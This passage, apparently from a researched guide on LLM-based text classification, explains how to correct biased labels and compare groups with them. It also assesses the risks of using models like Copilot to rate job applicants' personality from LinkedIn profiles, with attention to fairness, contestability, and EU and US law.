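The veto corrected the total much better than the individual labels. At the average invalid share of 7.5%, a set of 1,000 comments would contain 925 valid and 75 invalid ones. The veto would reject 42 of the valid comments and 23 of the invalid ones, leaving 935 labelled valid. That total is only 10 too high, but 52 of the 75 invalid comments would still pass, and nearly two thirds of the rejected comments would be valid.

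The regression used the same relationship as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, but solved it for all the models at once. For each pair of models, it predicted the share of one model's comments that the other would call valid from the true share of valid comments and the judge's TPR and TNR, all three of which were unknown. In total, there were 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns. Human labels for some of the models kept the estimates close to known values, with the greatest weight on TNR. Without these labels, the regression tended to reproduce the judges' bias. One labelled set was enough for the regression to match the best veto.

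Comparing the regression's 1.2 points with the veto's 2.8 overstates the regression's advantage, because 1.2 is the average of six errors and 2.8 is the largest of six. Each regression error comes from calibrating on five of the six labelled sets and testing on the remaining one. Guessing the average of the other five shares each time would have given an average error of 2.3 points, so the regression roughly halved the error of a simple guess. The regression assumes that a judge has the same TPR and TNR for every model's comments, and it doesn't change any individual label.

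### Moving the threshold

To correct individual labels, the evaluator needs more than a "present" or "absent" answer for each text. Many models can provide a score, such as the probability of answering "present" or a confidence rating. The evaluator labels a text "present" only if its score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold turns some false positives into true negatives, but also some true positives into false negatives.

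Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the scores rank the texts. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for scores that carry no information and 1 for a perfect ranking. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) found that the small model Qwen 3.5 9B reached an average AUROC of up to 0.80 across a range of classification tasks. A better threshold could therefore improve the labels on tasks of this kind, but the result is only weak evidence about personality.

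The same paper compared scores taken from the model's probabilities with confidence the model stated in words. The stated confidence was closer to the actual share of correct answers but ranked the texts significantly worse, and ranking matters more for moving a threshold.

The scores shouldn't be read as literal probabilities. Suppose a model gives "present" a probability of 6% and "absent" 2%, with the rest spread over other words. Software that allows only the two labels rescales these to 75% and 25%. *The Silent Vote* (2026) identifies this rescaling as a significant cause of overconfidence. The threshold should therefore come from labelled texts rather than a default of 50%.

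A threshold that works on those texts may still fail later. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on screening for phishing emails, warns that the false positive rate in use can differ substantially from the target. It tests conformal prediction, which compares each new text with known negatives. With 99 known negatives and a target of 5%, the rule labels a text "present" only if at most four of the 99 score as high or higher. This keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% on average, provided that the new negatives resemble the old ones, but it doesn't guarantee a useful true positive rate. Prompted models also tend to use few distinct scores (11 for Claude and 10 for GPT-4o in this study). If a tenth of the negatives receive the highest score, meeting a 5% target requires labeling nothing "present".

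A few labelled examples can improve a threshold, but not reliably. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested Jev, a model trained to give calibrated probabilities, on detecting misbehaviour by AI systems. Jev ranked cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.905, but labelled too few of them positive at a threshold of 50%. Fitting the threshold to ten labelled cases raised the median F1 from 0.71 to 0.79. On the benchmarks with validated labels, however, fitting to ten cases lowered F1 by 0.025. An automatic correction that used no labels also made the results worse.

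### Why a threshold can't rescue an uninformative score

J is the share of positives that score above a given threshold minus the share of negatives that do. If scores have the same distribution in both classes, the two shares are equal at every threshold, so J is zero. Raising the threshold might then reduce the share labeled "present" from 82% of each class to 50% of each, which would make the classifier look less biased but no more informative.

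The scores may still be useful when J is near zero at the current threshold. With the enriched prompt, Llama labelled over 99% of the Essays writers neurotic, so J had to be close to zero whatever the scores were. They might still have ranked neurotic writers above the others. The evaluator should calculate AUROC, or J at every threshold, before giving up on the classifier.

Yes-or-no labels alone provide no ranking for choosing which ones to change. Randomly changing a third of Llama's "present" labels for openness to "absent" would bring its total down from 77% to 52%. The total would then be right, but the individual labels would be worse overall. TPR would fall to 56% and TNR would rise to 53%, lowering accuracy from 58% to 55% and J from 0.14 to 0.09.

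### Worked examples and fine-tuning

If the scores don't separate the classes, the classifier itself has to change. The easiest option is to add worked examples to the prompt, preferably including negatives that the model tends to mislabel. There is little recent evidence that this removes the bias. Jain and colleagues' judges had a low TNR even though their prompt included a worked example and an instruction to analyse the mistakes first. That example was of valid feedback, so the study doesn't show what effect an example of invalid feedback would have had.

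Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, examined 199 prompts, 21 of them with examples, for labelling tasks in social science. In their model of whether a later statistical conclusion was wrong, the presence of examples accounted for only 0.1% of the explained variation. But the model also included F1, so that figure would leave out much of any benefit that came from more accurate labels. Baumann and colleagues still recommend including examples.

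Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model's parameters by training it on labelled texts. It can help a small model considerably. According to Di Cursi and colleagues' survey, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B predicted personality from Chinese counselling dialogues better than the much larger Qwen 1.5 110B in a 2024 study. But Fiedler cites several studies, the latest from 2025, in which models' judgements were still inaccurate after fine-tuning to match human labels.

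The dataset may also limit what training can achieve. Di Cursi and colleagues report that earlier systems trained on Essays generally reached between 55% and 65% accuracy. With classes of nearly equal size, that corresponds to a J of only about 0.1 to 0.3. If an essay contains little evidence of its author's questionnaire score, more training can't supply it. Their audit included neither worked examples nor fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much either would have improved the five models.

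Any of these changes produces a new classifier with new error rates, so the evaluator needs to measure the new TPR and TNR on texts that were not used to choose the threshold, write the examples or train the model.

### Comparing groups with biased labels

Researchers often use labels to compare groups, for example to ask whether one party's supporters post more hateful messages than another's. A classifier with the same error rates in both groups only shrinks the difference, by the factor J described earlier. If its error rates differ between the groups, it can create a difference where none exists.

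Suppose half the writers in each of two groups are open, and a classifier has a TPR of 84% in both groups but a TNR of 30% in one and 40% in the other. It will label 77% of the first group open and 72% of the second. With 2,000 writers per group, this false difference would be highly significant in a standard test, and collecting more texts would only make it look more certain.

Applying the same correction to two groups can make the comparison between them less accurate. Fiedler compared two models' answers to biology questions, using Mistral Large as the judge. The judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for those from Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw judgements put it 13 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. PPI++ with separate calibration sets correctly put Gemma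 ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points. Comparisons of traits between groups likewise need error rates measured in each group.

Baumann and colleagues measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 social-science tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with model labels. They counted a difference as real if it was significant with the human labels.

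| Labels from | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 1B** | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| **GPT-4o** | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| **Random labels** | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column is the share of hypotheses without a real difference for which the model labels showed a difference. The next two columns are shares of the hypotheses with a real difference. The overall risk weights the two kinds of hypothesis equally. When GPT-4o's labels led to a significant difference in the right direction, its size was still wrong by 41% on average.

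GPT-4o's labels produced false differences about three times as often as random labels did. Random labels have the same error rates in every group, so they mostly hide real differences. The models' errors apparently varied with the groups being compared. High accuracy did not remove the risk, which was 50% on one task with an F1 of 93%. The risk was highest, close to 70%, for results near the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05.

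These rates depend on the human labels being correct. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which made the reference labels more reliable but probably left texts that were easier to label than usual. When the human labels give a p-value close to 0.05, they are also a weak standard for judging whether a difference is real. The strongest model tested was GPT-4o, so the table doesn't show how often the models of late 2026 would lead to the same errors.

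The choice of model and prompt can also lead researchers to wrong conclusions. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intended it. They recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

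They also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. When they replaced some of the model labels with human ones, false differences still appeared in 30% to 38% of cases. Two statistical corrections based on ideas similar to prediction-powered inference produced far fewer, and one of them brought the rate down to about the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But the corrections missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture of human and model labels did.

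Analysing 100 human labels without the model labels gave false differences in about 10% of cases. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that also used model labels. Labels from a strong model reduced the risk only when very few human labels were available.

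## Deciding whether to use the classifier on people

Correcting a total does not correct the label given to an individual job applicant, who bears the consequences if it is wrong. An organisation that wants to classify people should first establish what the label is for and who will be harmed by errors. It can then ask whether the labels are informative enough, whether error rates differ between groups, and whether a person can contest the result.

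### What the label is for and who pays for its errors

Suppose an employer wants conscientious staff and has 100 applicants, 30 of whom are conscientious. A model with the same TPR (90%) and TNR (40%) as the invented letter classifier would label 27 of those 30 "present", along with 42 of the other 70. If the employer considers only these 69 people, the share who are conscientious rises from 30% to 39%. The other three conscientious applicants are not considered, and probably never learn why.

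Because the number of jobs is fixed, over-predicting a desirable trait makes the 27 applicants who have it compete with 42 false positives. When the trait is undesirable, such as narcissism, the applicants wrongly labeled with it lose their chance at a job.

Employers may eventually notice that someone they hired is not conscientious, but they almost never find out how a rejected applicant would have performed. You can therefore learn very little from a vendor's record of satisfied employers about how often the classifier rejects conscientious applicants, and that record can't replace a test sample that includes people the classifier would reject.

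If a recruiter uses the same label only to choose an extra interview question, an error wastes a few minutes. Using it to reject people requires much stronger evidence.

### LinkedIn profiles rated by Copilot

In a 2026 study, Härtel tested whether a language model could supply such evidence from LinkedIn profiles. Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, rated 406 profiles twice for the Big Five, narcissism and intelligence. Härtel compared the ratings with the profile owners' test scores.

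The highest correlation was 0.24, for intelligence, followed by 0.20 for openness and extraversion. For less visible traits, Copilot did no better than chance. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the earlier formula, ½ + arcsin(r)/π, also gives the chance that the model puts two randomly chosen people in the right order. That chance is 58% for intelligence and 56% for extraversion.

Human readers seem to do slightly better on extraversion. *Personality perception based on LinkedIn profiles* (2017) found that people using a profile picked the more extraverted of two people 60% of the time. That study used different profiles, so the gap of 4 points could be due to the sample.

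The profiles probably contain more information than Copilot extracted. *LinkedIn, LinkedIn on the screen* (Härtel, Schuler and Back, 2024) trained a simple statistical model on 64 features that human coders had recorded, also for 406 LinkedIn users. The model's predictions correlated at 0.41 with intelligence test scores and at 0.35 with self-reported narcissism. Even at 0.41, the model puts only 63% of pairs of people in the right order.

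Copilot's two ratings of the same profile correlated at up to 0.81 for the more observable traits, but as low as 0.31 for others. At 0.31, about 40% of people would move from one half of the ranking to the other between runs. By the standard formula for repeated measurements, averaging ten runs would raise the reliability from 0.31 to about 0.82, but stable ratings can still be wrong. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three times on the Facebook posts of 1,000 people. Repeated ratings correlated at 0.73 or more for every trait, but the ratings' average correlation with self-reports was only 0.29.

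Härtel also reports a positivity bias, but models don't always have one when they judge social media users. Peters and Matz found that both GPT models rated people too low on conscientiousness and agreeableness and too high on neuroticism. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo and Settanni, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also underestimated agreeableness and conscientiousness. People write LinkedIn profiles to impress employers, which may partly explain the difference. An employer therefore can't use a correction from a study of Facebook posts to adjust ratings of LinkedIn profiles.

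### Inflated scores and compressed scores

Positivity bias alone need not change a ranking. If a model adds 0.8 points to everyone's score, the order stays the same. But Härtel also found that Copilot's ratings fell within too narrow a range, which makes the real differences between people small compared with the model's random errors.

The invented applicants below have scores on a scale of 1 to 5. In the third column, the model adds 0.8 points to every score. In the fourth, it also shrinks the differences between applicants to a fifth of their real size. The random errors are the same in both columns: +0.2, −0.1, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.1.

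| Applicant | Test score | Inflated | Inflated and compressed | Compressed, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4 |
| **B** | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4 |
| **C** | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4 |
| **D** | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4 |
| **E** | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4 |

The inflated scores keep all five applicants in the right order. After compression, A, who has the lowest test score, ranks above D, who has the second highest. Rounding to whole numbers gives all five the same score, so the employer has to choose by some other method.

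For two applicants whose real scores differ by d, the chance of ranking them correctly is

Φ(k × d / (σ√2))

where k is the share of the real difference that the model preserves, σ is the standard deviation of its random error, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. With a real difference of 1 point and a σ of 0.2, the chance is over 99.9% if k is 1 and 76% if k is 0.2. Compression is harmless only if the errors shrink along with the differences.

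Uniform inflation still matters if the employer uses a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 3.5, only D and E pass on their test scores, but C also passes on the inflated scores. Lowering every score by 0.8 points removes the inflation, so C no longer passes, but random error leaves D just short, at 3.3. Adding a constant to every score or stretching the scale can't fix Copilot's ranking, because the correlation stays at 0.24.

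### Error rates in different groups

Inflation does change the ranking if it is greater for some groups than for others. Härtel reports adverse demographic effects. *In the Blink of an AI*, OwnYourAI's summary of the study, reports that Copilot rated women as more open than men, although their test scores did not differ. Copilot also wrongly rated older people as more conscientious, extraverted and narcissistic, and less neurotic.

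Compression makes such differences more damaging. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same real scores, but the model adds 0.1 points to everyone in the first group. If the model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the employer invites the top 10% overall, it will invite 10.9% of the first group and 9.1% of the second. If the standard deviation is only 0.2 points, it will invite 14.2% of the first group and 5.8% of the second.

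A model can treat groups unequally even if it ranks people equally well within each group. In the Facebook data, women's self-reports were significantly higher than men's only for agreeableness and neuroticism. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated women higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and their neuroticism ratings did not differ significantly between men and women. Yet Peters and Matz found no significant difference between men and women in how well the models' ratings correlated with self-reports. The unequal ratings become a problem when a recruiter ranks men and women on the same list, because they can move women up on traits where their self-reports were not significantly higher.

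An audit needs many people to find such gaps. If an auditor divided 406 people equally between two groups and two classes, each rate would come from about 101 people. For a TNR near 60%, the estimated difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The psychosis-risk study had more data and found a 16-point gap in TPR between under-18s and older participants, so gaps worth finding can be close to that margin.

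The auditor also has to choose which rates should match across groups, because an imperfect classifier can't have equal TPR, false positive rate and PPV in groups with different base rates. For example, if TPR and TNR are 80% in two groups, PPV is 80% in a group where half the people have the trait, but 50% where a fifth do. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* says that false positive rate and PPV can't both be equal in such groups unless prediction is perfect, but they can be if TPR differs. TPR is especially important for a scarce job, because it is the chance that the classifier accepts a suitable person.

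### Contesting a label

A person can contest a label only if they know that it exists and which text produced it. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* (2022) shows how hard the source text can be to identify. The audit covered Humantic AI, a commercial tool that predicted personality from job applicants' documents. If a résumé contained a LinkedIn address and an email address, the tool linked the two. It then produced the same personality profile for any later résumé containing that email address, however different the text. In one case, the email address belonged to a referee rather than the applicant.

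For each person, the organisation should keep the exact text, the prompt, the model version and the answer. An explanation that the model writes afterwards can't replace this record. Whoever reviews an appeal also needs other evidence, such as an interview or a test, and the authority to overturn the result. Running the same prompt again is a poor form of appeal, because with a reliability of 0.31 many applicants would get a different result by chance.

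### The law in December 2026

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk uses of AI. The main requirements for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other uses in the Act's Annex III. A type of system lawfully on the market by then can remain there without meeting them unless its design changes significantly.

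According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers will have to design high-risk systems to perform consistently and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. They will also have to declare the accuracy levels and relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Article 15 sets no minimum and does not mention TPR, TNR or differences between groups. A provider might declare 63% accuracy without revealing that J was zero, though a customer could object that accuracy alone was not the relevant metric.

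In its *Article 15* guide, the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS treats the suitability of an accuracy threshold as a judgement that depends on context. Technical standards may eventually narrow that judgement, but only the one on quality management had come out by October 2026, according to that month's update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to look for and correct harmful biases. Measuring error rates by ethnicity or health requires sensitive data, and the Digital Omnibus allows employers that use a high-risk system to process such data for this purpose if no other data will do. They must restrict access to the data and delete it after correcting the bias. The provision does not require employers to run these tests.

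The EU AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces since February 2025. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so a classifier that reads only the words of an application appears to fall outside the ban. A tool that also analyses an applicant's tone of voice in a recorded interview could fall within it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies alongside the AI Act. As adopted in 2016, the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate but sets no acceptable error rate. How this requirement applies to inferred traits is arguable, because "the model rated this person as neurotic" can be true even when the person is not neurotic. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Where it permits such decisions, it generally gives the person the right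 to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. It does not specify how much a recruiter must do before a decision is no longer solely automated.

In the United States, scrutiny of a selection method under federal employment law depends mainly on who gets selected. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer whose method disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex must show that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Under the four-fifths rule, introduced in federal guidelines in 1978, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. In the compressed-scores example above, the ratio was 5.8 / 14.2, or 41%. An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it did not change the statute.

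A classifier can pass the four-fifths rule without being accurate. One that labelled people at random would pass, because it would select every group at about the same rate. Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. A researcher can use each group's error rates to correct that group's total, but a US employer that used them to adjust individual applicants' scores could be breaking the law.

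### Are human assessors any better?

Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that people are biased judges too. Researchers at Saarland University found that applicants' political statements on social media influenced HR managers, and that an applicant's prospects fell when the recruiter held opposing views (*Restraint is key*, 2026). In earlier examples, clinicians over-predicted psychiatric symptoms more than GPT-5.1 did, and the Czech letter-writers' partners recognised extraverts far better than introverts. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring* (2026) encourages psychologists to use language models more widely for assessment, and stresses the value of people's own narratives as evidence.

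A model is also easier to test than a recruiter, because an auditor can submit the same résumé many times and change only the name and pronouns. Knowledge at Wharton describes such experiments, in which the models rated women and people of colour more favourably than White men with identical qualifications. An employer that knows about this bias can address it, but a recruiter's bias may go unmeasured for years.

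Even weak information has some value in a large pool. If an employer invited the top tenth of applicants by Copilot's intelligence rating, those invited would average about 6 points above the pool on an IQ scale, given a correlation of 0.24. About a third of them would still be below the pool's median.

An employer can manage a measured bias only while it stays the same, and several things can change it. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse, 2026) reports research with more than 13,000 participants, in which people who believed an algorithm was judging them tended to emphasise analytical strengths and play down empathy and creativity. A classifier calibrated on profiles written for human readers may therefore have different error rates once applicants know about it. People also change their existing profiles. The Next Web's *Workers are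 rewriting their LinkedIn histories* describes an analysis of 29.4 million US profiles, nearly a fifth of which had a changed title or description for a job the person had already left.

A shared classifier can also repeat one error across many employers. Suppose each of ten employers has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a suitable applicant. The chance that all ten reject that applicant is about six in a million if their errors are independent, but 30% if they all use one classifier that always gives the same answer. Recruiters share many prejudices, so the real difference is smaller, but a diverse group of assessors still gives an applicant more chances.

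The comparison with recruiters also leaves out a better alternative, which is to test the applicants. Härtel had test scores because the participants took the tests, and an employer can usually ask applicants to do the same. Applicants may flatter themselves on a personality questionnaire, but they can't easily do so on a supervised intelligence test. Guessing the score from a profile adds error to a measure that already predicts job performance imperfectly. Copilot's rating correlated with the test score at 0.24. If the test score correlated with performance at 0.3, and the rating was related to performance only through the test score, the rating would correlate with performance at 0.24 × 0.3, or about 0.07.

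The reply therefore justifies testing a classifier against the employer's current method, on the same applicants and with the same reference labels, but not using Copilot's ratings to rank or reject people. Härtel goes further and calls claims that language models can validly infer personality from LinkedIn profiles "potentially harmful". A newer model might do better, but its vendor would have to show this on the kind of applicants and texts the employer has.

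### What an auditor should ask to see

| Evidence | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| **The decision that depends on the label, and the stated cost of each error** | A tool built for research statistics now rejects individuals |
| **The source of the reference labels and the cut-off** | The prompt and the labels define the trait differently |
| **All four cells of the two-by-two table, plus invalid answers** | High accuracy hides a TNR near zero |
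| **PPV at the base rate among actual applicants** | The vendor's figure comes from a sample where the trait was more common |
| **A histogram of the scores** | Compression or ties make the ranking unreliable |
| **Two runs on the same people** | Labels change by chance |
| **TPR, TNR and selection rates by group, with intervals** | An acceptable average hides errors concentrated in one group |
| **Dates of changes to the model and prompt, and of each retest** | The error rates belong to an earlier version |
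| **The stored text and outcome for each contested label** | Reviewers can't see what the model read, or never overturn it |
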